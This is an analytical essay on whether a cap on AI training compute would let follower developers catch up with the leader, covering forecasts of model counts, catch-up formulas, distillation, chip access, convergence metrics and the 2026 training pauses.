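They tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and its intervals contained every observed number. This is weaker support than a test on new data would be, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. They did not fit it to 2024 data, and for that year it gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found. However, they had set the size of that year's largest run to its known value.

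Epoch AI's own near-term projection is similar, with about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. Both projections rely on the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited, and misses many small ones. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. Such forecasts are therefore likely to be far too small for a low cap.

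### Models, model families and developers

There would be fewer equal competitors than the 165 models forecast, because one developer can release several models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, or 2.75 models each. If that ratio held, Kumar and Manning's interval for 10^25 FLOP would correspond to between 37 and 111 developers at the end of 2028. That range is almost certainly too high. The forecast is cumulative and established companies keep releasing models, so the number of models per developer should rise.

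The number of new models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date is probably a better guide to how many companies are competing near the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are 14 to 16 such models each year from 2025 to 2028, with intervals running from 6 to 35. If each company released one or two a year, there would be roughly 7 to 16 companies at that level.

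Some models also share the same original training run. DeepSeek made R1 by further training its V3 model, and Epoch AI's projection counts the pair once. Epoch AI's list of 33 is less strict and includes OpenAI's o1 and o3, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built on an existing frontier model. A developer with three models from one large run has shown only once that it can train at that scale, and a company that fine-tunes Meta's Llama has not shown it at all. The relevant number for equalization is how many developers could train at least one model from scratch at the cap.

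Kumar and Manning's assumption about the largest run leads to an upper limit on that number. If the largest run takes half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can carry out a run of that size. If it takes 5%, there is room for 20. The same division works for a cap:

maximum number of runs per year = total training compute / cap

Total training compute in 2023 was an estimated 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have been enough for 13 runs of 10^25 FLOP but only one of 10^26. If the total has grown 4.1-fold a year since then, it is now about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for about 90 runs of 10^26 FLOP or 9 of 10^27. The number of developers would be much lower than the number of runs, since a few companies own most of the chips and would train several models each.

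### Would chips become easier to get?

Caputo expects a stalled frontier to make training chips easier to obtain. Kumar and Manning assume that training uses 40% of AI compute and that the largest run uses 5% to 50% of that. Under these assumptions, a cap that stopped only the largest run would free 2% to 20% of the world's AI compute. A lower cap that also shrank other large developers' runs would free more.

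The leaders might keep those chips to serve customers, which was a good business in 2026. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November that the price AI companies charge per token had fallen by nearly 60% since May. Usage and chip rents both rose, Observer reported. If demand grows that much when prices fall, customers could use a great deal of computing power freed by a cap on training.

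Rents could still fall in some places if a few large leases ended. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026) reported in late November that SpaceX had cut rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to 35%, and that Anthropic might not renew a deal for H200 chips. If a cap caused several big tenants to give up leases in the same month, smaller developers might get similar discounts.

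A follower also needs chips that are in one place, or at least well connected, and finding them can be harder than raising the money. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, written by analysts who help AI labs find chips to rent, compares renting a cluster to buying drugs. Some buyers can't purchase Nvidia's equipment without financial help from Nvidia, which gives Nvidia a say in who can enter. Governments have a say too. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.AI's next model into 2027. Z.AI was one of the seven followers that matched GPT-4's training compute, so a company can have the skill and funding to train at a cap and still lack the chips.

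### Why the number could fall

Investors accept the risk of backing a follower partly because it might become the leader and earn a leader's profits. Under a cap, no company can pull ahead by training a larger model. If the developers at the limit offer similar products, customers will choose the cheapest, and the profits meant to repay investors will shrink.

A simple model of the market shows how much this could matter. Let M be the profit that all developers at the cap earn together in a year, before they pay the fixed costs of staying there, and let F be those fixed costs for one developer. If they share the market equally, the largest number that can break even is:

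n = M / F

If F is $500 million a year, roughly the compute bill estimated above for training one new model at 10^26 FLOP each year, and M is $10 billion, 20 developers can survive. If a price war cuts M to $2 billion, only four can. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would reduce F to about $5 million, so even the $2 billion market would have room for 400 developers, although customers would presumably pay less for weaker models. These values of M are invented, and developers rarely share real markets equally. A leader with most of the customers could stay profitable while newcomers with equally good models went bankrupt.

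A cap would also remove one of the main risks of entering. Without one, a start-up that spends $205 million to match the leader may find its model hard to sell a year later because the leader has spent $800 million on a better one. With a cap, the start-up's model may still fall behind on methods, but a larger training run will not make it obsolete. For an investor who expects decent profits, a longer-lasting product could make up for the lost chance of a runaway success. It is unclear which of these effects would be stronger, and the answer probably depends on how fierce price competition became.

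The nearest published projection is the "conservative" scenario in Epoch AI's report. In it, AI progress disappoints, companies finish the clusters they are already building, and investment then levels off. Only one or two developers keep spending at the highest level, and about three new models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run. Even so, 61 models pass 10^26 FLOP by 2030, about a quarter of the 235 in the median scenario. The comparison with a cap is loose, because investors in this scenario are disappointed with what larger runs achieve. Under a cap, they might expect larger runs to work very well but be forbidden to fund them, and some might keep their money ready for when the cap ended.

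Some developers don't need investors who expect a profit from selling models. Google and Meta can pay for training out of advertising revenue, and the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list include an oil company, a chipmaker and a telecoms equipment manufacturer. A government might also find a cap attractive, since $205 million plus staff and experiments would buy its country the largest training run the law allowed. If profits at the cap were poor, independent start-ups like Inflection would probably leave first, and most of the remaining developers would be able to afford losses.

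## Estimate how fast followers would close the gap

A follower that can pay for a run at the cap still has to grow into it. Call its largest run so far R, and suppose it multiplies that figure by g every year. After t years its largest run is R × g^t. Setting this equal to the cap and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

t = ln(cap / R) / ln(g)

For the 10× follower at threefold growth, that is ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1 years. The table gives the times for all three followers, counted from the day the leader stops at 10^26 FLOP.

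| Follower | 2× growth a year | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× follower | 2.0 years | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10× follower | 3.3 years | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100× follower | 6.6 years | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The historical pace for notable models, about fourfold a year, falls between the threefold and fivefold estimates. If followers slow from fourfold to twofold growth, every catch-up time in the table doubles. Catch-up time grows with the logarithm of the starting distance, so the 100× follower needs only 3.3 times as long as the 4× follower, despite starting 25 times further behind.

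Developers increase their training compute in jumps. At a steady growth rate of fourfold a year, for example, xAI would have taken nearly two years to get from Grok-2's training compute to Grok-3's. A follower with a rich backer could also skip the intermediate sizes, while one without a backer might never get past the first stage of its business plan.

The formula also accounts only for compute. It gives the date when a follower can train at the cap, but the follower's model may match the leader's earlier or later, depending on the follower's methods.

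### How far behind followers are now

Published estimates usually measure the distance between developers in months of capability. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the frontier was at the follower's present level, from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the present frontier. Most published figures look backward, whereas a cap raises the forward-looking question. The two are related:

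forward gap = backward gap × (leader's past speed / follower's future speed)

A follower seven months behind will reach the leader's current level in seven months if it moves as fast as the leader did, and in 14 months if it moves half as fast.

Epoch AI measures these gaps on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two groups overlap heavily, but the averages cover different periods.

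Other tests produce different estimates even for the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute found DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, and judged that the gap had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Decoder reported that CAISI, a US government AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and concluded that the gap was widening. DeepSeek had done much better in mathematics than in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity or software development, so the choice of tests could easily change the estimate by a few months.

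Dario Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei heads one of these labs, and this is his description rather than a measurement. If he is roughly right, a cap would bring the American leaders level within months, and the longer times in the table would apply mainly to smaller entrants.

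All these figures depend on when companies release their models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argued in a December 2026 analysis that American labs often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It suggested adding about two months to the American lead to account for this. A leading developer under a compute cap could also be further ahead than its public products suggest.

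### What followers get from the leader

The catch-up formula treats g as a property of the follower, but part of a follower's progress comes from the leader. The best-known channel is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model on them. CNAS (2026), an American security think-tank, notes that the developer can choose questions that target particular skills.

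Training on a leading model's outputs has become more attractive as leading companies have come to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a problem and training rewards the ones that work. This search takes a lot of computing power. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now use more than half of their computing power for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that trains on the finished solutions avoids much of that search. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

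Followers also gain in less obvious ways. ChinaTalk calls the whole effect "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. Specialised datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks models train on, often become much cheaper some months after the leading labs have bought them. Followers can read papers, hire people and hear about promising techniques at parties, and some may steal secrets. They also learn from the leaders' successes that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

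The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how much distillation helps Chinese labs catch up. According to ChinaTalk's account of the estimate, the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. On past trends, this advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures.

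The conversion from compute to months is plausible. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, so a 16-fold advantage corresponds to ln(16) / ln(12), or about 1.1 years. Half of that advantage on a logarithmic scale is a factor of four. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses the same factor when it compares the benefit of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

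The estimate of 6.5 months is much less certain than the calculations around it, because IFP had little evidence to calibrate it with, mainly experiments such as DeepSeek's distillation of its R1 model. Epoch AI looked at similar evidence and tentatively guessed that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings were far larger on a mathematics benchmark than on a science one, so a narrow test can make a distilled model look more capable than it is. A model's size also limits how much it can learn through distillation. On the AIME mathematics test, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

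Sources disagree about how much factors other than distillation matter. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat above 6.5 months, because IFP's figure covers distillation alone. Epoch AI is more doubtful that copying ideas helps followers catch up, since large labs can copy small ones too, especially when the small ones publish their models. Hindustan Times describes much of China's progress as homegrown. Anthropic attributes China's progress to its labs' talent as well as to distillation and loopholes in export controls, though Anthropic sells the models being distilled and wants tighter controls.

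### When the leader stops

ChinaTalk concludes that if Chinese labs depend on American progress, an American slowdown would also slow China, which is encouraging for Americans who want one. Suppose following saves Chinese labs six months, and American labs hold each new model back for an extra six months. The Chinese labs would then have six months' fewer fresh models to learn from, and the balance might not change much. Hindustan Times reports a similar analogy of China as a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtake it.

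The water-skier analogy fits a hard cap less well. A water-skier sinks when the boat stops, but a follower can keep learning from a leader that has stopped advancing. The leader's last model is still available to its customers, its published papers are still online, and the data it bought last year keeps getting cheaper. A developer seven months behind has about seven months of the leader's discoveries left to copy, and runs out of them only as it catches up.

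So a halt should slow followers mostly near the end of the catch-up and after it. The ChinaTalk figures suggest that Chinese labs as a group would match the leader's last model in about seven months if they kept the benefits of following until they caught up, and in 13 or 14 months if they lost all those benefits on the first day. Both estimates assume that the labs' own compute keeps growing as before.

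The same reasoning can be applied to the three invented followers. Suppose their compute grows fourfold a year and their methods start level with the leader's, then improve by a factor m each year. The time until they match the leader's last model, as it was on the day of the cap, is

t = ln(leader's run / R) / ln(4 × m)

| Yearly improvement in the follower's methods (m) | 4× follower | 10× follower | 100× follower |
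|---|---|---|---|
| 3×, the recent pace | 0.6 years | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5× | 0.8 years | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| None | 1.0 years | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Even a follower whose methods stopped improving altogether would still arrive, because its compute would keep growing. Losing the leader's help delays it by months in most cases and by about a year and a half in the worst one. (The leader's own methods would go on improving under the cap, so matching its last model would not make the two equal.)

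A leader could cut off some of this help. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass copying, and Anthropic reports that early evidence suggests the data distillers collect has fallen by 90–99%. Anthropic still expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. In coding, a follower can see the model's actions even when its reasoning is hidden, and can test whether the resulting program works. The surest defence is to keep the best model private, but a company that can no longer train a larger model may badly need the revenue from the one it has.

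SemiAnalysis describes the gap between open and closed models as cyclical. A frontier lab jumps ahead with a new idea, others work out what it did, and the gap shrinks until the next jump. In each cycle, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model of the era. A cap that prevented the next jump might let the gap keep shrinking, although a new idea that needs little compute could start another cycle.

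Chips may be a bigger obstacle than the loss of a model to copy. In late 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If Chinese developers lost both sources entirely, they would keep about 55% of their supply. At fourfold annual growth, they would need around five months to recover the loss, but their growth would probably be slower.

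The losses would also be uneven. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can draw on stockpiles and other businesses, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes some reports forecasting that the Chinese lag will grow to nine months. Because a single growth factor for "followers" would hide the differences between developers, it would be better to estimate g separately for each one that could plausibly reach the cap, starting with the chips it can expect to get.

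### One country or the whole world

Under a worldwide cap, followers only need to reach a level that another developer has already reached. Copying works well for this, and by the time it stops helping, they are close to the limit.

If only the leader's country adopts the cap, a foreign follower can exceed it. If the 10× follower is in a country without a cap and its compute grows fourfold a year, it reaches 10^26 FLOP after 1.7 years. One year after that, it trains with four times as much compute as any developer in the capped country, and after two years with 16 times as much, even though the capped developers may by then be equal to one another.

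It would have to do this without a leader to follow. Epoch AI argues that only a lab's own innovations can take it past the frontier, because copied ideas and outputs mainly help it catch up. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, appears to agree. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought copying Claude could close the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass it. He also reportedly wanted to avoid angering the White House.

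This may slow the overtaking but is unlikely to prevent it if the hard cap lasts for years. The outsider can keep increasing its training compute after the capped leader has to stop, and more compute has usually produced better models, even for companies with ordinary methods. The capped developers could in turn copy the new foreign leader, particularly if it published its models, but they could not train at its scale.

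ChinaTalk expects the United States to keep much of its lead, but its argument concerns milder measures than a hard cap. For example, if American labs gave up half of their compute, their advantage over Chinese labs would fall from 16 to 1 to 8 to 1. By IFP's conversion, their lead would shrink from 13 months to a little under ten, before counting distillation. That loss would happen only once, whereas a cap on the size of training runs would let the ratio between the largest American and Chinese runs keep shrinking until it reached one. Under a national cap, the ratio would then fall below one.

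Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly distinguishes concrete American safety proposals from a full pause. It estimates that the proposals would affect the race with China by perhaps 1–2%, and notes that most people who discuss a full pause want a mutual one. A binding national cap would set the leader back far more than those proposals would.

The United States can use export controls to slow foreign developers without their agreement. About two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. If the controls cut the 10× follower's annual growth from fourfold to twofold, it would need 3.3 years to reach the capped level instead of 1.7. A national cap combined with strict chip controls could thus keep the leader's country ahead for longer, but holding foreign followers back would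 work against equalizing developers.

A worldwide cap looked far off in the autumn of 2026. Washington and Beijing both rejected Amodei's call for companies to pace frontier AI development, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called his suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology research, thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

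### Convergence without a cap

Some of the gap might close even without a cap. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leader whose training spending grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer whose budget stays at $1,000. Both benefit from growth in computation per dollar, at 1.4-fold a year, and from better methods, at 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

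They use a scaling law to turn effective compute into loss:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute can remove. With C₀ for the effective compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 FLOP, the gap in loss after t years is

ΔL = 1070 × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

The gap in loss starts at zero because both developers start with the same budget. It peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. In year ten the gap is less than half its peak, even though the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. The gap shrinks because the leader has already made most of the improvement available, while the meek developer is still slowly making it.

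The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older scaling law whose exponent is 0.057, Gundlach and colleagues find that the peak comes after about ten years. Their evidence from actual models is mixed. At a fixed price for running a model, scores converge quickly, but when they use parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looks constant or even seems to grow. They are also unsure whether the result holds for models that learn from reinforcement learning or synthetic data, since these models are no longer just learning to match a fixed body of human text.

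A more basic difficulty is that a small difference in loss may matter a lot. In the four-developer example, the formula gives the leader a loss of 1.80 and the 100× follower 1.90. Neither can get below 1.7, so the leader's remaining error is about half the follower's.

Suppose this also means that the leader's model fails at 1% of the steps in some task and the follower's at 2%. On a test of single steps they score 99% and 98%, a difference most customers would hardly notice. But when every step of a job must succeed, the leader's model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while the follower's has the same chance of completing only 34.

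Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up to the meek-models paper with several of the same authors, work out when convergence fails. They let P(C) be a measure of performance that never falls as compute rises. Two developers start from C₀, and their effective compute grows by factors a and b a year, with b larger than a. A metric is "meek" if, for every such pair,

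P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Any such measure with an upper limit is meek. On a test with a top score of 100%, for example, both developers eventually get close to 100%. For a measure without a limit, under some conditions on how smoothly it grows, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. Even a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute grows too fast, because the gap between the two developers then widens by the same amount every year.

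Fogelson and colleagues call the other measures "mighty". One is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Another is reliability counted in nines, where moving from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as moving from 90% to 99%. They compare two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours, wants it to be right, and will eventually find cheap models good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and will keep gaining from larger models.

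How much a cap would add depends on the kind of work. Where quality has a natural ceiling, cheap models may become good enough anyway, and a cap would mainly make that happen sooner. Where longer or more reliable performance keeps adding value, the leader's advantage could persist or grow unless something stopped its compute from growing faster than everyone else's. Convergence takes a decade or two in the meek-models calculation, whereas the catch-up formula implies that a follower whose compute is still growing could reach a cap in one to four years.

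### The pauses of 2026

Two leading companies paused or delayed some of their training in 2026, which might seem to offer a direct test of how fast followers would catch up. OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and the Associated Press reported a wider pause in late September. Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

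These interruptions are too short to show how fast followers catch up. A follower whose training compute grows fourfold a year adds about 5% in two weeks and 17% in six. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates of training compute are too imprecise to detect either increase. Capability gaps are also hard to measure over such short periods, because each company releases a major model only every few weeks or months.

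The companies also did not stop in the way a cap would require. Anthropic continued small-scale research during its delay, so it could keep improving its methods. It expected to train the larger model afterwards, and said it would extend the delay if its safety work was not ready. Followers had no reason to expect the frontier to stay fixed, and investors had no fixed target to fund.

Other changes in the same months would confuse any comparison. Chinese labs were losing access to rented chips and to some of the outputs they had used for distillation, so their lag might have grown even if an American leader made no progress. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 47 for the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The index had recently changed its methods in a way that disadvantaged Chinese models.

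The pauses provide some evidence about how rivals behave. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. If the American labs are only a few months apart, a delay of that length could change which of them leads. It would take a much longer pause to find out whether a developer ten or a hundred times smaller could catch up too.

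## Find what would still separate developers at the cap

When the followers reach the cap, every developer's largest run uses the same number of FLOP, but the leader may still have better methods. How much better depends on how fast methods improve and how far behind the followers are. Let a be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency rises each year. Let m be the follower's algorithmic lag in months, meaning how long ago the leader's methods were as good as the follower's are today. With equal training compute, the remaining ratio is

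E(leader) / E(follower) = a^(m/12)

Published estimates of a differ widely, partly because they measure different things, so the table covers a broad range for a six-month lag.

| Yearly improvement in methods (a) | Leader's remaining advantage in effective compute | Share of the original gap that remains | Remaining gap in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.7× | 44% | 3.1 |
| 6× | 2.4× | 56% | 3.9 |
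| 16× | 4× | 67% | 4.7 |
| 60× | 7.7× | 75% | 5.2 |

The last two columns assume that before the cap, the follower was six months behind in both compute and methods and compute was growing fourfold a year. They also assume that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the follower starts seven points behind. The cap removes the part of this gap due to compute and leaves the part due to methods, which is a fraction ln(a) / ln(4a) of the total.

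At threefold algorithmic progress, the leader's better methods help it as much as 70% more compute than the cap allows, and at sixtyfold progress, as much as nearly eight times the capped amount. The faster algorithms improve, the less a compute cap equalizes developers, because less of the leader's advantage came from compute.

The published lags between developers combine differences in compute and methods, so they can't be used as values of m. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold a year, seven months corresponds to a 4.3-fold gap in effective compute. If the leader trained with four times as much compute, it would have almost no advantage in methods, and a cap would close nearly the whole gap. But if both developers used the same compute, the follower's methods would be about 16 months behind,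 and a cap would close none of the gap.

### How much models differ at equal compute

Epoch AI lists six models released between July and December 2025 with estimated training compute of 4.2 to 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP each. Their capability scores range from 140.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 146.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a difference equal to about five months of progress at the frontier. DeepSeek's model is four months newer, which explains some of the gap. But Z.ai's GLM-4.7 came out three weeks after DeepSeek's, used slightly more compute and scored almost three points lower. The scores are uncertain by several points, so a comparison of any two models is weak evidence.

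A model trained with far more compute can also be weaker. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later. Grok 4 scored 147.1 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Both compute estimates are speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for GPT-5 to have used more compute than Grok 4.

The most systematic evidence covers an earlier period, from October 2022 to March 2025. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released in that period, using each model's training compute, release period and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance.

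That figure is weak evidence that a cap would equalize developers, because the training compute of the top models grew about 5,000-fold over the period. With so much variation in compute, other factors could hardly explain most of the differences. A cap would remove the variation in compute and leave the other factors, which Mertens and colleagues found to be large. On average, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently. By the paper's regression, if a model with DeepSeek's average efficiency scored 50%, one with Microsoft's would score about 75% at the same compute.

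Such large differences would probably shrink at a high cap, because the biggest efficiency advantages were among small models. The study also left out reasoning models and relied on rough outside estimates for many closed models. The variation it found within individual companies matters more for a cap. After allowing for release dates, a company's 90th-percentile models used compute 41 times as efficiently as its 10th-percentile models. Some of this reflects specialisation, but some is probably luck, which favours a company with spare chips because it can make more attempts.

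### What the leader could do with its spare chips

Most of the computing used to develop a model happens outside its final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. A cap on the size of each run would still allow all of this work, and would free the chips the leader had planned to use for a larger run.

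Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 615,000. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s. OpenAI could have carried out 27 such runs at once with the half of its chips that it devoted to research and development, while the 100× follower from the earlier example would struggle to complete even one.

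Suppose luck alone makes a run at the 90th percentile twice as efficient as one at the 10th, and that the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve. The best of 27 runs would then be about 1.7 times as efficient as a typical one, the same advantage as a six-month lead in methods when progress is threefold per year. The 27 runs would cost about $5.5 billion at the rental price used earlier, so most companies would surely look for a cheaper way to gain that advantage.

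Developers could run smaller experiments instead, but it is unclear how much having more chips helps with them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pre-training improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. The original experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, ran on a single machine with eight older chips. Any developer able to train at 10^26 FLOP has enough compute for research like that.

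However, the compute used to develop a new method has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter of innovations that needed almost none. Barnett's figures come from published papers, so they leave out failed attempts and many of the later tests that show whether an idea works at scale. Spare chips therefore probably let the leader find and confirm good ideas sooner, even if a follower has enough compute to develop most of them.

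The leader could also use the chips to run AI systems that help with its research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. If such help made the leader's methods improve fourfold a year while the follower's improved threefold, the gap would grow instead of staying at a^(m/12), and an initial advantage of 1.7× would become 4.1× after three years.

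Developers can also use the surplus to make synthetic data. A developer can have a finished model write problems and solutions, discard the bad ones, and train its next model on the rest. A rule that ignored this work would let the richest company prepare the best training data. This matters even more if the leader may keep an old model that exceeds the cap, since that model could generate data for a new one within the limit. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data. Counting that compute would put almost any leader's next model over the cap.

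The same article shows how much a cap would miss if it did not count reinforcement learning. From about September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches an older one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The article cites an estimate that developers can increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training would equal it after eight months.

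A developer can also spend more computation each time a model answers. Fogelson and colleagues consider two models with equal training compute but different budgets for answering. One technique is to generate k answers and use a checker to find a correct one. The success rate p then often follows a curve of this form:

ln(p) = −c × k^(−d)

With invented values of c = 0.69 and d = 0.5, the success rate is 50% for one attempt, 93% for 100 attempts and 99.3% for 10,000. If the leader can run 100 attempts and the follower one, their success rates differ by 43 percentage points. If both can run a hundred times as many, the gap shrinks to six points, but the follower still fails nearly ten times as often as the leader. The leader's advantage may be smaller on long tasks, because Fogelson and colleagues report that extra computation has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on the time-horizon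 measure.

A cap on each developer's total compute would force the leader to choose between these uses. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP a year for research and development, a company that used a tenth of it for one final run could train at 10^26 FLOP and would have as much left for experiments as any rival that did the same. The leader would still keep what it already knows, and Barnett's findings suggest that a clever team could still pull ahead on a small compute budget.

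### Can developers with less compute keep up?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference with better methods. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The smaller labs could try to invent better methods than the leaders. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to be efficient, and a risky experiment costs less when the training run is small. DeepSeek, for example, found a way to reduce the memory a model needs and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. But the larger labs can run more experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI therefore expects the richer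 labs to innovate faster, if anything. Barnett's low figures for compute are consistent with this, because a discovery that takes little compute can still come from the company that hired the person most likely to make it.

Copying looks more promising. An academic team came close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the general design of Google DeepMind's system. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute. Nobody can say how much of the ten-point gap came from the smaller run and how much from weaker methods, although Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient overall.

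Reasoning models spread at a similar speed. Several labs produced their own within months of OpenAI releasing o1. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after o1 was announced. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement, so the true lags were longer than the public dates suggest.

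Epoch AI still doubts that copying can overcome a tenfold gap in compute. Even a lab that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on experiments than on final runs, so imitation has not saved them most of the cost of research. Economists have found that when firms working on related technology increase their research by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2–3%. That benefit is far too small to make up for losing nine-tenths of its compute.

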